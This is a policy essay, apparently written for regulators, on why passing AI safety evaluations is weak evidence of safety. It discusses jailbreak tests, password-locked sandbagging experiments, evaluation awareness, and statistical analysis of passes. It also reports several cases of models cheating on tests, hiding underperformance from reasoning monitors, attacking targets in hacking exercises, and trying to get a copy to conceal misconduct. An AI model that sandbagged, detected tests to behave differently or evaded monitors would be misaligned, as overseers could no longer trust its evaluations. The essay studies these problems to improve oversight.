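Deliberate misuse is even harder to imitate, because attackers change their approach when one fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates two kinds of jailbreak test for this reason. The first uses a fixed set of prompts that attacking models wrote to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI took half of these prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data, so a good score on that half is better evidence than a score on familiar attacks. In the second, the attackers read Astra's answers and adjust over several turns, and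 Astra passes only if it resists every attempt within a given budget. A regulator should give more weight to this adaptive test. Both tests leave out the classifiers that OpenAI adds to the finished product, so in that respect they understate its protection.

The product can also change after the test. On 29 September, 26 days after Astra's release, OpenAI added an appendix to the card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An agent that works continuously encounters many situations that a chat assistant never does. A legal advantage based on the original tests would not automatically reflect such changes.

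### What the testers couldn't get the model to do

A model can score low on a capability test because it lacks the capability or because testers failed to elicit it. How much elicitation is enough depends on the danger. Barnett and Thiergart argue that for human misuse, testers need only elicit more than misusers could. A developer can help by giving testers more access than the public gets, such as a version without safety training and permission to train it further. For harm the model might cause on its own, testers have to come close to the limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart know of no way to show that they have.

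*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) measured what weak elicitation can miss. One team at UK AISI trained five models, some of which hid part of their ability on certain tests. Each hiding model performed normally when a prompt contained a secret password, so the researchers could check its full ability. It had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. A second team then received all five models without the passwords.

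Changing the prompts did not reliably restore the ability the models were hiding, but training on a single correct example of the test task restored it in every one of them. Training on examples from tasks where the model wasn't hiding anything failed. A tester who could only write prompts, or who trained the model on the wrong task, would have reported it as weaker than it was. Anyone who can download a model can train it, so a prompt-only test of a downloadable model measures less ability than a determined user could get from it.

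Taylor and colleagues warn against reading too much into the success of training. Models with a password lock may be easier to restore than models that underperform without having been trained to. The tests also had clear right answers, and both models that hid their abilities were built on Llama 3.3. For open-ended work, such as planning an attack, it is harder to tell what full performance would look like or to write a correct example.

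### The same behaviour under test

Evaluation awareness can bias a result in either direction. A model that recognises a test of its conduct may behave better than usual, or worse if it concludes that nothing real is at stake. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that on a capability test it may sandbag (deliberately underperform) or cheat. These effects depend on how well models can recognise a test.

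Li and colleagues credit Needham and colleagues (2025) with the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. The study gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which came from tests. It scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

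Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts, including many from tests that developers now use in their system cards. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were also better at detecting tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined, with scores above 0.7.

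Measuring this ability has its own elicitation problem. Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and put them to every model. When Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model, scores rose by as much as 0.08. The researchers also found that models' ratings depended partly on which AI had written the real-use transcripts, which accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation. Both studies assumed that the models answered honestly, but neither tested this.

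A model that recognises a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted, and may not act on it if it does. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate at which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. They also cite several experiments in which researchers changed how models behaved on safety tests by strengthening or weakening the internal signals linked to test awareness. Awareness can therefore affect a result, although these experiments don't show how much it affected any particular one.

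In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried to make a test that models would find hard to recognise. They had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. An automated grader flagged a few cases, and human reviewers judged the ones they read, which were only some of them, to be false alarms. When the task was ordinary, the models had great difficulty telling the simulation from real coding sessions. The best of them, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

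On the sabotage scenarios, however, the same models could tell the difference, often because the task was unusually sensitive. This kind of awareness is hard to remove by making the setting more realistic. Few models in real use decide how to retrain their own successors, so a capable model has reason to suspect a test whenever someone asks it to. Tests of the gravest risks, which regulators most want assurance about, therefore tend to stand out, even though a test of ordinary coding can be almost undetectable.

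In 12.7 per cent of cases, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned without prompting that it might be in a test. This rose to 17.1 per cent when it could reason first. For Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 26.5 and 36.3 per cent. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the testers couldn't read its reasoning. A mention is weak evidence of changed behaviour, because the models often went on to work as if the situation were real. Souly and colleagues concluded that they had some evidence against a tendency to sabotage, but could not rule out a model that sabotages only when it is confident it won't be caught.

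The 100 hacking exercises show how a model's awareness of being tested can make its attack rate misleadingly low or high. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend) in only 2 per cent of runs. Anthropic's later models considered this much more often, and they almost never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether the later models are better behaved or better at noticing when someone is checking, so their near-zero attack rate may make them look safer than they are. In 89 per cent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results from its tools were fabricated. A model that thinks it is attacking nobody may attack more freely, so Astra's 32 per cent attack rate could overstate how often it would attack on the real internet.

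That is a reason to treat Astra's number with caution, but not to ignore it. Mythos 5 had also described its target as simulated, although the target was a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found signs of the same belief in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic from real use. They recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real.

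OpenAI's own tests gave Astra a better result. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article from the software security company Socket, reports that Astra received 34 flags for more serious misconduct in OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its system card to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and should be considered together with the findings on evaluation awareness. The card also reports that OpenAI pushed Astra to underperform on tests without alerting the monitors that read its reasoning, and that Astra escaped detection. This shows that Astra can hide underperformance when instructed to. It is not evidence that Astra underperforms unasked, but it makes reasoning that shows no sign of underperformance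 weaker evidence of full effort than it was for earlier models.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a contrived scenario in which Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the cases. The post suggests that Astra may also have noticed the test in other cases but left this out of its reasoning. The suspicion is fair, but transcripts alone can't settle it. No transcript could count against the suspicion if awareness is inferred whether or not Astra mentions the test. Better evidence would come from signals inside the model or from records of its behavior in real use.

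Detecting deliberate underperformance is difficult even for specialists with plenty of access. In Taylor and colleagues' game, the second team also had to decide which of the five models were hiding ability. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, and classified one model correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it found a hiding model it had missed, but it was still right about only two of the five, while random guessing would average 2.5.

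The first team had deliberately made the task hard by training the hiding models to imitate a weaker model's answers and giving honest models odd habits that looked suspicious. This is closer to a developer trying to fool a regulator than to a model picking up the behaviour by accident. One game with one team of testers also can't give a reliable detection rate. The clearest lesson for regulators is that removing hidden underperformance was easier than detecting it. Training on the test task always restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. A regulator that only needs to know how capable a model is can use the higher score without determining why the first one was lower.

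### How much a pass should change the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the value of a pass. Suppose that 20 per cent of the models submitted for a test are unsafe. Safe models pass 95 per cent of the time and unsafe ones 30 per cent. Of 1,000 models, 760 safe ones and 60 unsafe ones pass, so the chance that a passing model is unsafe is

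$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.30}{0.20 \times 0.30 + 0.80 \times 0.95} = \frac{60}{820} \approx 7\%.$$

A pass lowers the chance that the model is unsafe by almost two-thirds. But if unsafe models also pass 95 per cent of the time, perhaps because they recognise the test and behave safely during it, then 190 unsafe models pass alongside the 760 safe ones. The chance that a passing model is unsafe is then $190/950$, or 20 per cent, the same as before the test. The two tests look much alike from outside, because safe models rarely fail either one and both produce mostly passes.

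All four assumptions affect the pass rate of unsafe models, which is the figure that separates the two cases. A test catches an unsafe model only if the danger could appear in the situations tested, the testers know how to elicit it, the model doesn't hide it, and there are enough runs for it to show. Suppose each of these conditions holds with the same probability, given that the ones before it hold, and that an undetected unsafe model passes as often as a safe one.

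| Chance that each condition holds | Chance that the test catches an unsafe model | Pass rate of unsafe models | Chance that a passing model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 69% | 30% | 7% |
| 70% | 24% | 72% | 16% |
| One condition never holds | 0% | 95% | 20% |

A pass is very weak evidence of safety if it depends on four conditions that each hold only 70 per cent of the time. Strength in one condition can't make up for the absence of another. If every unsafe model recognises a test and behaves safely during it, ten million more runs would still leave the chance that a model is unsafe at 20 per cent.

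Defenders of testing can rightly reply that an imperfect test is still informative whenever unsafe models pass it less often than safe ones. Barnett and Thiergart partly agree. They think developers should run evaluations even when nobody can justify the assumptions behind them, but should not use the results to argue that a model is safe. This restriction seems too strict when there is good evidence about the test's error rates, since a fall from 20 to 7 per cent is a real gain. It is sound when there is no such evidence, because a pass could then lower the figure to 7 per cent or leave it at 20.

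The reply is strongest when the danger comes from ability or carelessness rather than concealment. If a small model can't plan laboratory work even when testers try hard to draw out the ability, it probably can't help anyone make a weapon. Testers can also check whether a test detects the behaviour it targets. In the hacking exercises, Mythos 5 attacked in 60 per cent of its runs, so other models' low rates mean more than they would if no model had failed. In another set of tests, UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued acts of sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6. Tests that separate models in this way are informative, though a model that is better than the others at recognising a test could still pass it without being safe.

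A regulator can usually learn more from a failed test than from a pass. In the first example, 140 unsafe models and 40 safe ones fail, so a model that fails has a 78 per cent chance of being unsafe. A regulator could reasonably block a release when a model fails without treating a pass as enough for approval.

A test can even fail honest models and pass one that is hiding its ability. In the first part of Taylor and colleagues' game, the testers flagged all three honest models and one of the two that were hiding ability, so the only model they cleared was a hiding one. Five models are far too few to estimate a pass rate, but the example shows how a test that penalises unusual behaviour could favour a model that has learned to look normal.

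Credit can change the starting figure of 20 per cent. If a valuable reward attracts developers who gamble on a false pass, or if developers choose which results to submit, a larger share of the models that pass will be unsafe. If half of the submitted models are unsafe and the test is unchanged, that share rises from 7 to 24 per cent.

A second test helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. A model that passes two such tests, each with the error rates of the first example, has about a 2.4 per cent chance of being unsafe. If unsafe models that passed the first test pass the second as often as safe ones do, the chance stays at 7 per cent. Two sets of simulated scenarios that a model recognises equally well come close to adding no information in this way. A simulation combined with a review of the model's conduct in real use comes closer to two tests with unrelated mistakes.

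## How results improve without risk falling

Even a test with a low error rate measures only the model version the developer submits. People then decide how to score the answers, which results to publish and how long to rely on them. Any of these choices can improve the reported result without reducing the risk to the public.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. It isn't a safety test, and a high rank brings publicity rather than legal credit. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. In a smaller sample from early 2025, they found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased versions on the main leaderboard before launching Llama 4, and that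 Google had tested 10. The organisers published scores only for models that providers released.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of one of them, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. If a developer enters $N$ identical copies, and chance moves each score by a bell-curve error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best score will on average exceed the true one by

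$$m_N\,\sigma, \qquad m_{10}\approx 1.54,\quad m_{27}\approx 2.00,\quad m_{50}\approx 2.25.$$

The margins of error in the Cohere experiment imply a $\sigma$ of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 22 points by luck alone.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly noted that the two copies' margins of error overlap, but this does not answer the criticism, because a provider that keeps its luckiest score benefits from that noise. Its better argument is that new users keep voting after release, so the effect of luck fades. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It was also right to reject a simulated gain of about 100 points, because the figure depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. *The Leaderboard Illusion*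 is also inconsistent about this gain, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and 50 points for 20 in another.

A one-off safety evaluation has no equivalent of the new votes, so the chosen version's result still partly reflects luck unless someone retests that version on new questions.

Some of the gain from selecting the best-scoring version of a model reflects real improvement. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that is probably too wide to be all luck. LMArena argues that the purpose of a benchmark is to help providers find their best model. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that without the unpublished scores, outsiders can't tell whether a winning model succeeded on its first attempt or its twenty-seventh.

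Developers can also publish test results late. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that summarises a model's tests and limits. Google told the magazine on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that more safety information was coming. A week later it still hadn't published a card. The tests may have gone well, but people were using the model before anyone outside Google could check.

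### Training for the test and repairing the known fault

Singh and colleagues also measured what a developer can gain by training for a known test. They trained versions of one model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts that resembles the leaderboard, rose from 23.5 per cent with no Arena data to 49.9 per cent with 70 per cent Arena data, while its results on other tasks improved little.

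LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show that a model's score on the live leaderboard would double. That is a fair defence of the leaderboard, but many safety tests, like ArenaHard, are fixed sets of questions with an automatic grader, so the experiment matches them more closely.

A result just inside a limit can be due to chance rather than tuning. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher's article on the watchdog group the Midas Project, describes a rule xAI set for itself in August 2025 not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent. (Gallagher calls this an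 honesty rate but describes it as just below the limit, which suggests a rate of lying.) On a test of 1,000 questions, chance could move such a score by 3 points either way, so a single score of 49 isn't enough to show tuning. It would be much more suspicious if many developers' results clustered just under their limits.

A repair can also improve the score far more than it improves safety. A model might have 100 weaknesses that attackers are equally likely to use. If testers find 10 and the developer fixes them, repeating the same attacks would show failures falling from 10 to none, but the risk would have fallen by only a tenth. New testers who are just as thorough would find about nine more weaknesses. The block rate for Claude Fable 5's new classifier, which covered one known technique, may overstate the safety gain in the same way.

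Training a model not to misbehave might even teach it to hide its misbehaviour. In June 2026 the research organisation METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and noted that the model cheated on tests and concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI had also seen it try to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported such conduct, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR added that it might worry more if later models showed far less misconduct, since they might have learned to evade detection. If training penalises only the misconduct a monitor catches, a model can avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by misbehaving where the monitor can't see. OpenAI reduces the pressure to hide misconduct by not training against the model's written reasoning. METR thinks a normal test before release can't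 rule out such evasion, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Results with or without safeguards

A developer can test a model before adding safeguards to see what it can do, or afterwards to see what users can get from it. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies reported only one of the two. Anthropic reported what "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 could do but not how well the finished models resisted misuse. Google did the opposite for Gemini 1.5. Only OpenAI's report on its o1 model gave both.

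To show why this matters, they gave four models chemistry questions too mild to trigger refusals, then rewrote the questions as realistic requests for dangerous help.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

A report that measured only knowledge would not distinguish GPT-4o from o1, although GPT-4o obeyed far more of the dangerous requests. If the report measured only obedience, o1 would look much like Gemini 1.5 Pro, although anyone who got past o1's safeguards would have a more knowledgeable assistant. All four models are now old, and Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so these comparisons are an illustration rather than a safety assessment.

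If the law gives credit for testing a model either with or without its safeguards, a developer with a capable but well-guarded model will prefer to report the test with safeguards, and one with a weak but obedient model will prefer the test without them. Both reports could be accurate. Evaluators now sometimes get versions with and without safeguards. For example, OpenAI gave METR the finished GPT-5.6 Sol and a version METR calls "railfree".

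### The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think

A developer may also keep using an old evaluation after upgrading a model. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 with Deep Think, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes as an optional setting for complex problems. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu write in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that Google gave Deep Think to safety testers before subscribers.

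On 12 February 2026 Google released an upgraded Deep Think. It scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think*. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any.

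A spokesperson replied that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Gallagher reports, Google added that further safety tests had shown the model was safe to release. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the upgraded Deep Think had already been running on this new model. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) partly supports her by calling the upgrade the technical foundation of 3.1 Pro. But the new card describes 3.1 Pro as based on Gemini 3 Pro, so Google's first answer may have been loosely true.

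The evaluation in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) focused on Deep Think mode and found that the model reached none of the company's critical capability levels, although its abilities had grown. Its average score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks scored relative to human performance, rose from 1.04 to 1.27. It was also better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro, but Deep Think did not improve its hacking further.

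Google justifies reusing evaluations with what it calls a "safety buffer". It sets an alert threshold below each critical level, and if a model stays under the alert, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next scheduled test will reach the critical level. It also promises to test whenever it detects a significant jump in capability. This is sensible for small upgrades, but it suited Deep Think poorly. The puzzle scores suggest a jump, even if part of the gap probably comes from comparing Deep Think with the ordinary mode. More importantly, Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, so Google had no buffer left for that risk and needed new evidence. It says it had some, but outsiders had to wait a week to examine the results. The later card makes it unlikely that the upgrade was dangerous by Google's standards, but it doesn't show that the old evaluation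 was enough.

Reusing an earlier model's evaluation results is easier to justify when the new model is weaker. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the results for Gemini 3 Pro because Flash is less capable. When the new model is stronger, an evaluator can check whether the old conclusion still holds, as METR did for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR measured the new model's abilities and looked for other changes that might matter before concluding that its earlier finding of low risk was still valid. Google has since clarified when it reassesses new versions, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the company's revised framework.

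### How the scoring rule moves a result

METR's main measure of capability is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR had trouble measuring this for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, Sol hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules.

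| How METR counts a run with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model and its answers are the same in every row. METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

The 270-hour result would be the most flattering on a leaderboard, but 11.3 hours would be the most favorable under a capability threshold, where a developer gets credit for a model that can do less. If a regulator required extra safeguards at 50 hours, for example, Sol would avoid them only under METR's usual rule. Under that rule, a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly also lowers its measured capability and moves further from the threshold.

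METR's rule is still reasonable for its own purpose, since finding a leaked answer doesn't prove that a model could have done the work. At 11.3 hours, Sol would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR judged that Sol had not reached the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework, but it based this on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, not on the 11.3-hour figure.

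A poor scoring rule can also reward a model that makes no judgements at all. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Its headline score, $F_1$, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). A program that always answers "unsafe" has perfect recall, and its precision is simply the share of records that are unsafe, $\pi = 0.527$. Its score is therefore

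$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi} = \frac{1.054}{1.527} \approx 0.69.$$

The program outscored five of the 21 real models, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. If the score were the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, the program would get 0.5, the same as guessing.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A safety score may also rise because the model is more capable overall. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often this happens. They combined 12 ordinary capability tests into one score that captured about 71 per cent of the variation among 26 chat models. They calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score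 means safer.

| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. A developer could therefore report progress on safety by training a larger model, without changing its safeguards. Some of that progress would be real, because a model that repeats fewer misconceptions misleads fewer people. But the larger model would also be more useful to someone building a weapon, so total risk could rise along with the safety score.

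The choice of formula also affects how closely a measure tracks accuracy. On the same language test, two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations with accuracy of 0.96 and 0.20. The first correlation is higher because that measure also rewards correct answers.

Later tests of the idea have given mixed results, partly because they examine different kinds of safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures whether models choose harmful actions when given the chance, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and Chatbot Arena ratings, its measure of general quality. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that more capable models planned long computer tasks more safely. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes early evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more.

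Wang and colleagues found both patterns within a single benchmark, R-Judge. Models with more general knowledge were better at sorting safe from unsafe records overall (a correlation of 0.71), but hardly better at recognising harmless ones as safe (0.16). Such figures are fragile. The correlation between R-Judge's measure of recognising harmless records and a test of refusing harmful tasks was −0.64 with seven models, but 0.02 with 18. The work is exploratory and covers models from 2024 and 2025. Overall, the 2024 finding holds up fairly well for tests of knowledge and judgement, but poorly for tests of conduct. A regulator would have to check each new benchmark rather than assume either pattern.

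### Gaming, error and the evidence on legal credit

A score that improves without a fall in risk doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Gaming is deliberate, and most of these cases have an innocent explanation. METR's three figures reflect a real difficulty in measurement. A developer that fixes a reported jailbreak has made a real improvement, though it is a mistake to treat it as a general one. Even Meta's 27 versions may be partly ordinary practice, since Singh and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually finish training with several candidates to choose from. Internal messages about the aim, or a version built only for the test, would be better evidence of gaming. Intent matters when a regulator sets a penalty, but much less when the regulator decides how far to trust a score, because an accidentally inflated score is just as misleading.

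None of these cases shows a developer gaming a safety test to gain a legal advantage. The leaderboard offers reputation, and xAI and Google were applying rules they had written themselves. The closest evidence about motive comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher quotes him as writing that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could have forced a costly slowdown. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. The policy was voluntary, but a law with the same consequences would presumably create the same pressure.

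There is better evidence that the law affects what companies promise. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for it. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached. She sees this as an attempt to minimise legal commitments. It may also be ordinary caution, since a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has good reason to promise only what it is sure to deliver. On either reading, the company makes the standard easier to meet, which has much the same effect as making a test easier to pass.

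Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks against practice in high-risk industries, and the median score was 18 per cent. They found that companies had weakened some commitments without a clear justification, and that phrases such as "may consider" made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its word. The law has probably done some good. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five leading developers published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though some still lack numerical thresholds or truly independent audits.

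Direct evidence on legal credit may be scarce because the credit is new. The European Code dates from July 2025, and California's audit clause takes effect only in January 2027. Developers also run many of the tests themselves, so outsiders would rarely see gaming. The lack of a proven case is therefore weak evidence that legal credit is harmless. Developers already choose which results to report and when, even when only their reputation is at stake, and a legal reward would give them another reason to do so.

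## Evidence from cars, banks, medicines and factory inspection

Regulators of cars, banks, medicines and factories have rewarded good scores on measured indicators for decades. In each field, someone has also measured the real outcome separately from the indicator, which nobody can yet do for the most serious AI risks. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much of a measured improvement is real once a reward depends on it.

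### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

A manufacturer can't sell a new car in the United States without a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). To get one, it has to submit results from a laboratory test in which the car runs on a dynamometer (a treadmill for cars) through a published sequence of speeds. In 2006 Volkswagen was developing a diesel engine for the American market, where much stricter limits on nitrogen oxides were about to take full effect.

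Supervisors at the company then realised that they couldn't design an engine that would both meet the limits and attract enough buyers. Engineers working for them produced software that recognised the test sequence. It let the emissions controls work well enough to pass during a test but weakened them on the road, where the car sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount. Some engineers objected, and a supervisor told them, in effect, not to get caught. The company admitted all this in a statement of facts attached to the US Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*.

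In its larger diesels, the group cheated by injecting less cleaning fluid into the exhaust during ordinary driving. The cars could then go further between services without a bigger fluid tank, which would have taken up luggage space.

Volkswagen also improved the deception over time. In 2012 parts began to fail in some cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, which strained the exhaust system. They reprogrammed the cars to start in road mode and to check the angle of the steering wheel, which nobody turns during a laboratory test. Volkswagen installed the new software in older cars during maintenance and told customers it was an improvement.

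Repeating the official test would never have exposed this. Researchers from West Virginia University measured three cars on the road, and two of them, both Volkswagen diesels, emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen employees learned of the results around March 2014. California's regulator questioned the company for well over a year and received false explanations. In March 2015 it approved the group's larger 2016 diesels after Audi employees told it that those engines did not have the same problem. Volkswagen confessed that September. By then, regulators had threatened to withhold certificates for its 2016 models, and one employee had defied instructions and revealed that some cars behaved differently on the dynamometer.

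By then the group had sold about 585,000 of the cars in the United States. It paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, on top of settlements worth about $11 billion.

Evaluation awareness in AI closely parallels the Volkswagen case, but Volkswagen's engineers had to build the ability to recognise tests themselves, and they left emails about it. A model may learn this ability during training without anyone intending it, so investigators might find no one to blame. Exhaust is also much easier to check, because instruments can measure the same gases in the laboratory and on the road, whereas no instrument can measure the chance that a released model will help someone build a weapon.

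### Fuel ratings before and after the law used them

One company's fraud doesn't show how common gaming is. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) examines the whole European car market, where a laboratory test also produces each model's rating for fuel use and carbon emissions. Labels and advertisements had used these ratings for about a decade, but before 2007 no European policy depended directly on them. The EU then announced a limit on the average emissions of the cars each manufacturer sells. If manufacturers had left their cars unchanged, their fines would have averaged €1,250 per car. Several countries also began to base car taxes on the ratings.

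Reynaert and Sallee used records from a Dutch fuel-card company to measure how much fuel cars actually burned. The records covered 66 million visits to filling stations between 2004 and 2015 by more than 250,000 drivers, who entered their mileage each time. Cars built before 2007 used slightly more fuel than their ratings indicated, and this gap was fairly stable. The gap then grew quickly, and cars from the 2014 model year used on average over 50 per cent more fuel than their ratings indicated. The pattern was similar for all manufacturers.

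Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65 per cent of the measured improvement since the policy began was false. For example, if a car's rated fuel consumption fell by 2 litres per 100 kilometres, its real consumption fell by only about 0.7 litres.

Manufacturers removed side mirrors from test cars, taped over the seams in the bodywork and over-inflated the tyres. Much of this probably broke no rule, because the European procedure did not expressly forbid modifying the test car. The manufacturers also funded the tests, which outside laboratories ran.

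This is some of the best evidence on how legal credit affects the gap beyond the effect of concern for reputation, because the test and the labels existed before the law began to reward a low rating. But it is a before-and-after comparison, so something else might have changed at the same time. Most of the drivers had company cars and employers who paid for the fuel, so they had little reason to drive economically. That could widen the gap in every year, but it doesn't easily explain why the gap grew so much in newer models.

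About a third of the improvement was real. As in the incentive model, real performance can improve even when gaming accounts for most of the rise in a score. The fuel records can't show how much of the real improvement manufacturers would have made anyway.

Reynaert and Sallee also found in simulations that car buyers gained from gaming on balance, even when it fooled them. Gaming lowered manufacturers' compliance costs, and buyers gained more from the resulting fall in prices than they lost from inaccurate ratings. This calculation excludes climate damage, which other people share. At $40 per ton of carbon, the emissions cuts that existed only on paper would have been worth $1.2 billion a year across Europe between 2010 and 2014. AI customers could be in a similar position if gaming brings them a model sooner or with fewer restrictions while other people bear most of the risk. A regulator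 therefore can't count on customers to complain about a gamed evaluation.

### Crash ratings and the untested side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, can't approve or ban a car. Its ratings and awards influence buyers, so they offer manufacturers a commercial reward rather than legal credit. In 2012 it added a test in which the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. Such crashes largely miss the car's main front structure. Nearly every car already had a good rating on an older test in which more of the front hit the barrier, but drivers were still dying in frontal crashes.

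Just Auto reported that 13 manufacturers responded by changing the structure of 97 vehicles, and that nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

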